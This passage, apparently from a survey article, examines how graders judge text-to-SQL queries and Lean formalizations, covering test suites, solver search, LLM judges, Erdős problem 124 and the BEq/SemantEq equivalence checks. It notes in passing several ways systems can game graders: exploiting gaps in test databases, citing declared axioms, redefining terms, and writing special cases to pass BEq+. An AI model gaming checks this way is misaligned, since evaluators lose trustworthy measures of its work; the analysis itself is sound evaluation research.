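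The new answers eliminated 92.1% of the spurious programs on average, but for 9% of the questions they also eliminated the correct ones. Some people made mistakes or read the question differently, and some altered tables made no sense, such as one in which a person died before being born.

### Testing on many databases

A text-to-SQL benchmark has a reference query, so a computer can work out the expected result for any number of databases without asking people. Zhong and colleagues used this to replace the single test database with a *test suite*, a set of databases chosen to expose likely mistakes. For a reference query that asks for people aged 34 or over whose name contains "Alice", the method works as follows:

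1. Make many "neighbours" of the reference by changing one thing at a time, such as "34 or over" to "over 34", "Alice" to "Bob", or dropping a condition.
2. Generate random databases with the right tables and columns. Include values from the reference and others close to them, such as the ages 34 and 35.
3. Keep a database only if it separates the reference from a neighbour that none of the databases kept so far could separate from it.
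4. Pass a candidate only if its results match the reference's on every database kept.

The neighbours represent mistakes that nobody has seen yet. A suite that separates "34 or over" from "over 34" must contain someone aged exactly 34, so it will also catch other queries that get this boundary wrong.

Zhong and colleagues built test suites for 1,034 questions from Spider, a widely used benchmark, and regraded 21 systems. On average, 6.5% of a system's queries had passed on the original database but failed the test suite, rising to 11.0% on the hardest questions. The researchers also read 100 queries that the suite accepted but an older clause-by-clause comparison rejected, and found all 100 equivalent to the reference.

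Random databases can still miss a difference between two queries if it shows up only in rare cases. "Dogs younger than the average age" and "dogs no older than the average age" return different results only if some dog is exactly the average age, which rarely happens in random data. Zhong and colleagues never saw a system exploit such gaps, but they warned that systems could begin to do so once researchers started optimising for the new score.

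Random databases can also contain records that could not occur in reality. In a table of basketball games, the condition that team A won should select the same games as the condition that team A scored more points. A random generator that doesn't enforce this rule may record a win for the team with fewer points, and the test suite will then reject a sensible query.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

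Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, search directly for a database on which the two queries return different results. Their program, SpotIt, turns the queries into constraints on an unknown database and passes them to a *solver*, a program that either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or shows that none exist.

In the paper's example, a table has a whole-number column called `id`. One query asks for every id greater than 1, and the other for every id greater than 2. SpotIt first considers tables with at most one row. If x is the unknown id in that row, the constraints are:

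- The first result contains x if x > 1, and is empty otherwise.
- The second result contains x if x > 2, and is empty otherwise.
- The two results differ.

If x is 1 or less, both results are empty. If x is 3 or more, both contain x. If x is 2, the first query returns 2 and the second returns nothing, so only a row with id = 2 distinguishes the queries. A test database with the ids 1, 3 and 4 would not have shown the difference.

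The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the candidate and the reference on the benchmark's own test database, and continue only if the results match.
2. Search for a separating database with at most one row per table.
3. If the solver finds one, run both queries on it in real database software, since the constraints do not capture every detail of SQL. If the results differ there too, fail the candidate.
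4. If the solver shows that no such database exists, allow one more row per table and search again, up to five rows.
5. If the search is still empty at five rows, pass the candidate. Also pass it if the solver runs out of time or the queries use a feature that SpotIt can't encode.

The last rule makes SpotIt lenient in doubtful cases. Another version, SpotIt+, also reuses each separating database found for one system to test the other systems' queries for the same question.

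### What an empty search proves

If two queries return different results on some database, that database proves that they differ, and anyone can check this by running both. If a search finds no such database, it proves only that none exists within the search's row limit. For example, "Which cities have at least six customers?" and "Which cities have at least seven customers?" return different results only when some city has exactly six customers. If the search limits the customer table to five rows, both queries always return nothing.

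Such misses do occur. SpotIt builds on an earlier checker called VeriEQL. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) reports that a fifth of the query pairs VeriEQL had marked as "checked" in one collection were different, and that showing the difference for two of those pairs required databases with more than a thousand rows.

In tests of SpotIt, raising the row limit from one to two exposed many more differences between queries, but raising it beyond three added few. This suggests that five rows are enough to expose most of the differences SpotIt can find, though the tests can't show how many differences appear only in far larger databases.

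For some simple queries, mathematics supplies a limit that is always high enough. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* gives the example of two queries for the names of VIP customers. One returns each name once, and the other returns it once per customer. They agree on every database with one row, and differ once two VIP customers share a name. For queries that only match values and join tables, with or without removing duplicates, the paper proves that any two that differ already do so on a database with at most

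2ʷ × n rows

Here n is the number of times the longer query refers to a table, and w is roughly the largest number of columns, in any one reference, whose values affect how often a result is repeated. For the VIP queries, n and w are both 1, so the limit is two rows. If a search up to this limit finds no database on which two such queries give different results, they are equivalent. The theorem doesn't cover queries that select groups by their size, like the ones about cities with six or seven customers.

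*Bound to be Complete* (2026) describes a newer checker, SQLUTION, that avoids the row limit. It represents each query by a formula for how many times a given row appears in the result, then uses a solver to check whether any row could appear a different number of times in the two results. If the solver proves that no row could, the queries are equivalent. Otherwise, it returns table contents on which they differ.

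Each benchmark has its own rule for whether duplicates count. BIRD, the benchmark used to test SpotIt, compares results as sets of rows, ignoring duplicates, so the two VIP queries are equivalent under its rule on every database. This rule works if the user wants to know which names occur, but not if she wants to print one label per customer.

### Lower scores and a different ranking

Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten leading text-to-SQL methods on 1,533 BIRD questions. The table gives the share of queries accepted for the six that did best on BIRD's own test database, with the SpotIt+ figures in the last two columns:

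| Method | BIRD's test database | Rank | SpotIt+ | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B | 71.32% | 1 | 57.82% | 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% | 2 | 59.13% | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% | 3 | 55.02% | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% | 4 | 59.00% | 2 |
| CSC-SQL, 7B | 69.17% | 5 | 57.95% | 3 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67% | 6 | 55.80% | 5 |

Measured accuracy fell for all ten methods, by 10.2 to 14.3 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 11.3 to 14.2). Four kept their places in the ranking. The new order at the top is not very secure, since only two questions separate first and second place.

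The method that had been in first place fell 13.5 points because 207 of its queries matched the reference on BIRD's test database but not on the one SpotIt+ found. There may be more such queries, because SpotIt could not encode about 3% to 6% of the matching pairs and so let them pass.

SpotIt's coverage was much worse on Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark, where it could encode only 51% of the matching pairs for GPT-5 and 61% for a method called OmniSQL. It still found that 8 of GPT-5's 57 matching queries and 16 of OmniSQL's 46 were not equivalent to their reference queries.

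### When two queries differ, which one is wrong?

A separating database shows only that the candidate and reference queries have different meanings. The candidate may be wrong, the reference may be wrong, or the original question may be ambiguous enough to justify both. We therefore can't conclude that ordinary grading mistakenly gives models credit for more than a tenth of the questions.

One BIRD question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The normal values are "-" and "+-". The reference query is meant to exclude both with the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, but SQL treats the second part as a separate condition, which is always false, so the query excludes only "-" and counts "+-" as abnormal. The candidate query correctly excludes both. The two queries return the same date on BIRD's test database, but SpotIt found a database with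 one patient whose value is "+-". There, the reference returns her birth date and the candidate returns nothing. All ten methods correctly disagreed with the reference on this question.

Another question asks how many male patients met a list of conditions about tests, diagnosis and treatment. The reference joins the patient table to the examination table and counts the rows, so it counts a man twice if he had two examinations. The candidate uses `DISTINCT` to count each man once. (The paper's discussion swaps the two queries, but this description follows the SQL it prints.) Both queries return 2 on the test database. Klopfenstein and colleagues call the question ambiguous, because a hospital might want to know its workload or its number of patients. The question uses the word "patients", though, so the candidate's reading seems more natural.

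The researchers examined a random sample of 50 mismatches from the method that had ranked first. The candidate was wrong in 26% of them and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the rest, the reference was wrong. If this sample is representative, only about 54 of the 207 mismatches were errors by the model, accounting for about 3.5 points of the 13.5-point fall. The pattern was stronger for the 36 questions on which SpotIt+ separated all ten methods' queries from the reference. The reference was wrong in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the methods were wrong in only 2.

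SpotIt is therefore better than ordinary execution at testing whether two queries mean the same thing, but its scores are not necessarily better estimates of how often a model is right. When the reference query is wrong, a stricter comparison rejects correct answers that a looser one would have passed by luck.

Faulty references are common in these benchmarks. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples whose reference queries are public. SQL experts audited the examples with the help of an AI agent. The errors include unclear questions as well as wrong queries. One BIRD example equates "grades 1 through 12" with "K-12", which includes kindergarten.

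Jin and colleagues then took 100 random BIRD examples, corrected the 48 that had errors, and reran 16 open-source systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while two other systems fell nine places. The rankings before and after the corrections were weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.32 on a scale where 1 means the same order.

In six of the examples, wrong queries still gave the right result on the available data, so a correct reference was not enough. One task was to find the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The original query sorted the times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00" because the character 1 comes before 2. The mistake did not affect the result until Jin and colleagues added a driver with a lap of more than eleven minutes.

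Comparing a candidate query with the reference query cannot reveal an error that both contain. One system lost credit on two questions after the reference queries were corrected, because it had left out `DISTINCT`, as the human annotator had. For each question, the system's query and the original reference query were both wrong, even though they may have been equivalent on every possible database.

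### Using a language model to judge equivalence

Comparing results can also be too strict. If a user asks who the oldest person is, a query that returns a name and an age is a good answer, but it fails if the reference query returns only the name. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes semantic equivalence from a weaker kind for business use. Two queries are *weakly equivalent* if they will probably give the same results on real data, or if trivial edits would make them equivalent. Language models can judge either kind, and graders differ in which they require.

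*Functional Entropy* (2026) tests for strict equivalence. Its prompt tells the model to reply "Not Equivalent" if the queries would give different results on any valid database, and forbids any explanation. The standard is clear, but a model seems unlikely to apply it reliably without room to work through an example.

The grader in *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026), a study of a financial system, is closer to the weak kind. It fails queries that don't run and passes those whose structure matches the reference after tidying. For the remaining 40% or so, a language model compares the two result tables in light of the question. In a sample, the model's verdicts matched human judgments at least 94% of the time.

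A judge of this sort can raise scores considerably. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), 73.5% of 3,840 responses to questions about Chicago crime data matched the reference result. A language model judged another 459 equivalent, which raised the score to 85.5%. Its reasons, such as an extra column or weekday names in place of numbers, sound acceptable, but nobody checked the 459 verdicts. The judge also saw only responses that did not match, so it could not catch accidental matches like the one about Curie's birth year.

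Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, grade queries without a reference, because users of a deployed system ask questions for which nobody has written one. A language model lists what the question requires, such as columns, totals, filters and groupings, then makes a similar list from the query and compares the two. This would catch the Curie error, because the question has a filter on birthplace and the query has one on birth year. It also avoids faulty references. But the grader has no access to the database and must assume that every table and column in the query exists, so it can miss mistakes about what the data contain.

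### When execution results mislead the judge

It seems sensible to give a language model the results of running both queries as well as their text. A Google study tested this on queries with *AI operators*, which call a language model inside the database, for instance to decide whether a film review is positive. Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Shift*, graded generated queries with two existing prompts, each with and without the execution results. One prompt, "Explain & Compare", asks the judge to explain both queries and compare the explanations. The other, "Miniature & Mull", asks it to imagine a small database on which they might differ. The table shows the results for BigQuery, Google's database system:

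| Grader | Correct queries accepted | Flawed queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 36.0% | 90.9% |
| Explain & Compare | 76.0% | 90.9% |
| Explain & Compare, with results | 84.0% | 81.8% |
| Miniature & Mull | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| Miniature & Mull, with results | 56.0% | 90.0% |

When the judge was given the query results, the first prompt led it to accept a query that used `UNION DISTINCT` where the reference used `UNION ALL`. Both commands combine two lists, but only `UNION DISTINCT` removes duplicates. The test data happened to contain none, so the results were the same. The judge accepted the query even though it also had the text of both queries, which showed the difference.

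This example shows the problem clearly but is weak evidence of how common it is. The percentages imply that only 11 of the 36 BigQuery queries were flawed, so the drop from 90.9% to 81.8% is a single query. The results also helped the judge accept two more correct queries, and they made no difference with this prompt on a second database system.

The second prompt did better at first because the judge made up its own data. In another case, a candidate left out `DISTINCT` but still passed on execution accuracy, again because the test data had no duplicates. The judge made up a database with duplicates and rejected the candidate. However, it also rejected about a third of the correct queries, and adding the real results made it less accurate overall.

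Alrashed and colleagues got the best results by splitting each query into its ordinary part and its AI part, running these separately, and having the judge assess each one. The judge also saw execution results with this method, but it still caught the `UNION` error. It accepted all the correct BigQuery queries and rejected 90.9% of the flawed ones.

The AI part of a query needs separate treatment because even different results are weak evidence that two AI prompts ask different things. Two queries that counted positive reviews of the same film returned 9 and 11 only because one asked the model to "determine if" a review was positive and the other asked "Is this review positive?" Without AI operators, a difference beyond formatting or row order shows that two queries are not equivalent, but a match on one database is little evidence that they are.

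If a search finds a database on which the two queries return different results, the grader can show it to the judge. This makes the judge's task much easier, whether the judge is a person or a model. For the patient-count queries, the judge would see one man with two examinations and decide whether the number of patients is one or two.

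## Can a verified proof establish something other than what was asked?

Running two database queries on test data can show that they differ, but not that they always agree. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that covers every case. This shows that the proved statement is true, but it may not be the statement somebody wanted proved.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks definitions, theorems and proofs written in its formal language. A small core program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from Lean's axioms and from earlier results. Most users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. A theorem in Lean looks like this:

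`theorem odd_add_odd (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b) := ...`

In English, if a and b are odd integers, then a + b is even. The proof goes after the `:=`.

Suppose a mathematician wants a proof of this theorem, but a typing error turns `Even (a + b)` into `Even (a + a)`. Lean will accept a proof of the mistyped statement, since twice any integer is even. The proof is valid, but it doesn't prove the theorem the mathematician wanted. Lean's kernel reliably checks whether a proof establishes the statement it is given, but doesn't compare that statement's content with what was asked.

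*Autoformalization* is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean, usually by a language model. If the model mistranslates the statement of a theorem, Lean may certify a different theorem. If it translates the statement correctly but changes the proof, Lean can still certify the right theorem, but the argument it checks will differ from the one on paper.

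Such translations now accompany a lot of new mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### The two versions of Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is number 124 on erdosproblems.com, a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom.

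The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Choose several different bases, each at least 3. From each base d, take any of the powers 1, d, d², d³ and so on, using each at most once, and add up everything taken. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 8 is 7 + 1, and 100 is 81 + 3 + 16. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is such a sum, provided that the bases d₁, …, dᵣ satisfy

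1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

That is the easier of two versions. The harder one comes from Burr, Erdös and colleagues (1996), in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*. They differ as follows:

| | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Two problem collections by Erdős, 1997 | The 1996 paper |
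| Allowed powers of each base d | 1, d, d², … | Only dᵏ and above, for any fixed k ≥ 1 |
| Extra condition on the bases | None | No common factor above 1 |

Starting at dᵏ removes the 1s, which help fill small gaps. For example, with k = 1 and the bases 3, 4 and 7, no sum equals 8. The restriction also explains the condition on common factors. The bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 satisfy the inequality, but all their powers from the first upwards are multiples of 3, so no sum of them can equal a number that is not a multiple of 3, such as 100. The 1997 wording omits the restriction, and proving that version does not help with the harder one.

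The Lean community discussed Aristotle's proof in a forum thread archived as Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem Erdős had posed in at least one source, but that it was very easy, about the level of a mathematics competition. The problem had been open for almost thirty years, but Bloom doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and written it down wrongly. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

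Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, call the case a misformalization, meaning that the Lean statement failed to express the problem. Bloom's account doesn't support this, because the statement matched what Erdős wrote in 1997. Aristotle's theorem is true, but it has the same content as the 1997 problem and not the 1996 one, so whether it answered the question depends on which text is the reference.

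Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a library of formal problem statements, now gives the two versions as separate theorems. In May 2026 it listed a solver only for the easier one. OpenAI's later release, in October, solved many Erdős problems, so the harder version may no longer be open.

The same difficulty affects counts of solved problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI system that attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. For problem 138, the system resolved a variant that Erdős had also posed, but the main problem stayed open. Problem 741 uses the word "density", which is roughly the share of the whole numbers that belongs to a set. This share may keep fluctuating as we count further, so mathematicians define density in several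 ways. The system disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another, while a third reading remained open.

### Defects in Lean benchmarks

Researchers measure how well AI systems prove theorems with sets of Lean statements, most of them translated from textbooks and competitions. A system usually scores a point for each statement it proves. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked five such benchmarks and found several kinds of defect. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) supplies the second example in this table:

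| Defect | Example | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Missing part of the conclusion | An inequality, without the question of when the two sides are equal | Easier |
| Special case only | A theorem about real and complex spaces, stated only for complex ones | Usually easier |
| Contradictory assumptions | A condition that a number is the smallest of its kind, written so that no number satisfies it | Trivial, since anything follows from a contradiction |
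| Wrong range | "Positive integers" translated as a type that includes 0 | Harder, or impossible if the claim fails at 0 |
| Lean's arithmetic | Subtraction of natural numbers, where 2 − 3 = 0 | Easier, harder or impossible |

The last defect arises because Lean's operations must always return a value of the right type. The natural numbers have no negative members, so 2 − 3 returns 0. Dividing by zero also returns 0, as in 2 / 0. The rule a − b + b = a holds for ordinary numbers but fails for Lean's natural numbers, because 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3 instead of 2.

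Omitting an assumption makes a theorem stronger, since it must then hold in more cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an exercise about linear maps whose Lean version omits the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. The result is true in any dimension given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, although they say it needs the assumption. The Lean statement is therefore provable and more general than the exercise.

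Sometimes the original problem is wrong. One benchmark problem asks for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It sets u = y − 2x and gives the solutions as

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ

The pair x = 1 and y = 4 satisfies the equation, with u = 2. The left side is then 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct formula swaps x and u, giving 2 + √3. The Lean version copies the mistake, so a grader that checked only faithfulness to the source would not flag the formula.

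Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for defects by running automatic checkers on 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero and 796 about subtraction. Most warnings only mark something worth examining, but 398 came with machine-checkable evidence of a fault. Half of these were in ProverBench, whose files declared axioms that a system could cite instead of proving anything. Another 79 were counterexamples to the statements. Many problems appear in several versions, so these counts don't give an error rate.

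The checkers also miss most errors of meaning. In the original version of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, they certified only 5 faults among 371 problems. *Ground False* combined provability checks in Lean with a language model and human review, and judged 204 of 367 ProofNet statements unfaithful. Of these, 104 were false, and the other 100 were not false but did not express the original problem. In six other benchmarks, the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%.

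False statements lower scores. If 104 of 367 statements are false, even a perfect system can prove at most 72% of them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that their checkers had shown to be faulty and gave both versions to two systems. Neither system proved any of the originals, but one proved three of the corrected versions and the other proved two. Weakened statements raise scores, and pass rates fell when the researchers replaced those in ProofNet with corrected ones. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible total score is not evidence that the individual statements are right.

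### Expert review and a fixed statement

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark published by the research group Epoch AI, is meant to prevent these errors by having each statement finalized before any system attempts it. It contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and a system must prove or disprove each one in Lean.

Bloom was responsible for deciding what the statements should express. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes posed problems ambiguously and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version for his website. When a problem had several candidate versions, he chose the one that best captured its spirit for the benchmark, usually the hardest. A rule like that would have favoured the 1996 version of problem 124.

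Fifty of the Lean statements come from Google DeepMind's library. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each translation for faithfulness. For the library statements, Adamczewski and Bloom describe only choosing among the available versions, so the benchmark also depends on how careful the library's contributors were.

A program called Comparator then checks each submission against the trusted statement. It applies four tests:

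1. The submission must prove a statement identical to the trusted one.
2. Every definition the statement depends on must also be identical. Otherwise, a system could redefine "prime" so that a conjecture about primes became trivial.
3. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. This excludes `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof that Lean treats as an axiom.
4. The kernel must accept the whole proof when Comparator runs it again from scratch.

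The last test guards against faults elsewhere in Lean. Versions before 4.20.0 had a bug that let the `apply?` command report success without a proof that had passed the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 system relied on this bug.

Requiring an identical statement causes no false rejections of reworded theorems here, because every system receives the exact statement to prove, although the same requirement would be far too strict for answers about Marie Curie's birthplace. But it can't correct an error in the trusted statement. If Bloom or a library contributor has misread a conjecture, Comparator will accept a proof of the misreading.

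Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. An early solution to Problem 74, which concerns graphs (networks of points joined by lines), shows that reading a proof can still be useful after Lean has accepted it. The formal solution establishes that a function with a certain property exists, without naming one. Bloom and Adamczewski read the argument and think it works for a specific function that grows like log n / log log n. Lean certified the weaker claim because that was the claim in the trusted statement.

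### When Lean checks a different proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" in finite time, meaning that a smooth flow can stop being smooth. OpenAI also released a formal proof in Lean, as Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two proofs in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that they do not always prove the same intermediate results.

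The paper first illustrates this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for that argument in Lean. The model instead wrote a correct proof using the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, which shows that the theorem is true but not that the user's argument was sound.

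Autoformalization encourages changes in meaning when the only test of success is whether Lean accepts the result. The model revises its translation until it passes, and it isn't rewarded for staying close to the original. A faithful translation of a wrong proof can never pass.

The main mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns an estimate for a function F of two periodic variables with an average of zero. N is the rate of change in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹F is the zero-average function whose rate of change in that direction is F. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. For each m, the two versions are, with constants C and K that don't depend on F:

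OpenAI's paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean version is weaker. Including another order of derivatives can only increase the right-hand side, so the paper's estimate entails Lean's, just as "Warsaw" entails "Poland", but not vice versa.

The difference comes from a choice in the proof. Both versions break F into waves, each with a frequency k. Undoing N can multiply a wave's size by up to about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by about (1 + |k|)ᵐ. A bound on m + 4 derivatives of F limits the size of the original wave to about (1 + |k|)⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Multiplying the three gives

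(1 + |k|)⁻³

In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite because the power is greater than 2, and that is enough for the paper's estimate. The Lean proof instead uses a sum with a fourth power, which is also finite but requires one more derivative of F.

The other mismatch is a bound on a pressure term, used to show that two solutions of a problem must be the same. Let B measure the difference between the solutions within a region of size R, and let A measure the gradient of that difference. The paper's bound is

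(C / R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]

and Lean's is

C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

The final terms of the two bounds agree, but Lean's bound also depends on A. The paper limits B in terms of A but not A in terms of B, so we can't eliminate A from Lean's bound to recover the paper's. Lean's result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in the time interval, while the paper's holds at almost every moment. The arguments behind the two bounds also differ.

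Bastounis and colleagues object to treating the Lean proof as a check on every step of the paper. They accept that Lean has established the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI's code repository describes its contents as "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" the paper. That description is fair if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes every intermediate estimate.

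The mismatches hardly matter to someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up. They matter more to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another proof, because the Lean results that Bastounis and colleagues examined need five derivatives. She would have to check the paper's own argument for four.

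## How can a program tell a reworded theorem from a different true one?

Comparator requires an identical statement, which can't work for autoformalization, where the model writes the statement itself. A correct translation may have "0 < x" where the reference has "x > 0". Requiring a Lean proof that the candidate and the reference are equivalent, meaning that each implies the other, would allow such rewordings, but Lean can also prove this for unrelated theorems.

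### Any two proved theorems are equivalent

Mathlib proves that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational. To prove "if 5 is prime, then √2 is irrational", we may assume that 5 is prime, but we don't need to. We can ignore the assumption and cite the theorem about √2. The other direction works the same way, so the whole proof fits on one line:

`example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) := ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => Nat.prime_five⟩`

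Each `fun _ =>` takes the assumption and throws it away.

If the reference R is a theorem, "R if and only if C" is provable exactly when the candidate answer C is provable. Testing for equivalence with a proved reference therefore only tests whether the candidate is true, so a true answer passes even if it states a different theorem.

A weak prover partly hides the problem. If it can't prove C from the library alone, it has to use R, so a successful proof shows a real connection between them. A stronger prover needs R less often. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "1 + 1 = 2 if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem". This equivalence became easy to prove in Lean after Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, a formalization it announced in September 2026.

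### Equality by definition is too strict

Lean also has a much narrower test, which counts two expressions as *definitionally equal* if Lean can turn one into the other by computing and unfolding definitions. This test treats 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 as the same statement. But it separates x + y = z from y + x = z, because showing that the order of addition doesn't matter takes a theorem. The result also depends on how the library defines things. Lean defines addition of natural numbers by recursion on the second number, so n + 0 is n by definition, while 0 + n = n needs a proof. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) points out that 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 are not definitionally equal as real numbers.

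Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, tested definitional equality on 200 pairs of candidate and reference statements. Experts judged 70 of the pairs equivalent. Definitional equality accepted eight of these and no others, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 11%.

### BEq and BEq+

Liu and colleagues wanted a test between these two, and their answer was to restrict how the prover may search. Their grader, BEq, handles each direction as follows:

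1. Assume one statement as a theorem, with `sorry` in place of its proof.
2. Try to prove the other with `exact?`, a command that looks for a library theorem or assumption that finishes the proof.
3. If that fails, have a language model write short proofs using only eleven basic commands.
4. Accept the direction if a proof works and uses the assumed statement.

For example, one statement is about a group with an even number of elements, and the other is about a group whose number of elements leaves no remainder when divided by 2. The proof turns one condition into the other and applies the assumed theorem. BEq accepted 51 of the 70 equivalent pairs and none of the 130 non-equivalent pairs. A majority vote of 16 verdicts from the language model DeepSeek-V2.5 accepted 60 of the equivalent pairs but also 25 of the non-equivalent ones.

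*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) replaced BEq's language model with a fixed list of proof strategies, creating BEq+, which runs on an ordinary processor. *ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark for translation between proof assistants, also replaced the model with fixed commands to make its scores reproducible.

Poiroux and colleagues also made ProofNetVerif, the main test set for graders of this kind. It has 3,752 candidates written by language models, each with the informal statement, a reference in Lean, and a human label for whether the candidate is faithful to the informal statement (1,142 are). An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), reports a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3% for BEq+. Recall was 62.5% when the reference was short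 and 29.6% when it was long. A grader that misses half the right answers badly understates how good a system is, but it can still compare systems. Across 65 combinations of model and method, scores from BEq+ and from human graders had a correlation of 0.97.

### How unrelated pairs still get through

A search through the library could make unrelated truths look equivalent, so BEq requires a proof to use the assumed statement, and BEq+ makes the same check when it tries `exact?`. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) shows two ways around these restrictions, both with ProofNetVerif pairs that people had labelled not equivalent.

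One problem is that a command meant for tidying up can prove the goal by itself. The reference in the first pair is the theorem that multiplication of integers modulo n is associative. The candidate is a different fact, about remainders of products of natural numbers. BEq+ tries to derive the reference from the candidate by lining up the two statements and simplifying. This leaves associativity to prove, and a command for routine algebra proves it without using the candidate.

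A proof script can also name the assumed statement without needing it. In the second pair, the reference is the theorem that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space have disjoint open neighbourhoods. The candidate states only that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which is hardly more than the definition. The script that derives the reference from the candidate cites the candidate to show that the sets are disjoint. The reference already assumes this, so Lean uses that assumption instead, and a library theorem completes the proof. The candidate appears in the script but not in the *proof term*, the fully explicit proof that Lean's kernel checks.

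BEq+ is least reliable when the reference theorem is easy to prove. *AIProver* (2026), which uses BEq+ to reward a model during training, points out that if automation can prove a theorem unaided, it can also prove it from any other statement. BEq+ will therefore accept a special case of the theorem, such as "3 + 0 = 3" in place of "n + 0 = n for every n". A model rewarded this way could learn to write special cases.

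Yu and colleagues assembled 50 pairs of unrelated statements that Lean could prove equivalent, and BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of them. They chose the pairs to trigger this error, so the figure doesn't show how often it occurs. Of the 2,236 pairs that ProofNetVerif labels not equivalent, BEq+ wrongly accepted 2 with its own strategies, 4 when they added the search program Aesop, and 16 with the language model GPT-5.6 Luna. The errors were few but became more common with stronger provers. Strengthening the prover also raised the share of clearly equivalent pairs that BEq+ accepted, from 60.7% to 68.9%.

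### SemantEq's four kinds of step

SemantEq (pronounced "semantic") starts from a list of permitted changes to a statement. Two statements are equivalent if a chain of such changes leads from the reference to the candidate and another leads back. There are four kinds:

| Step | Before | After | Always reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rearrangement | "U is open and x is in U" | "x is in U and U is open" | Yes |
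| Rewriting with a library equation | "(1/90) × S = c" | "S/90 = c" | Yes |
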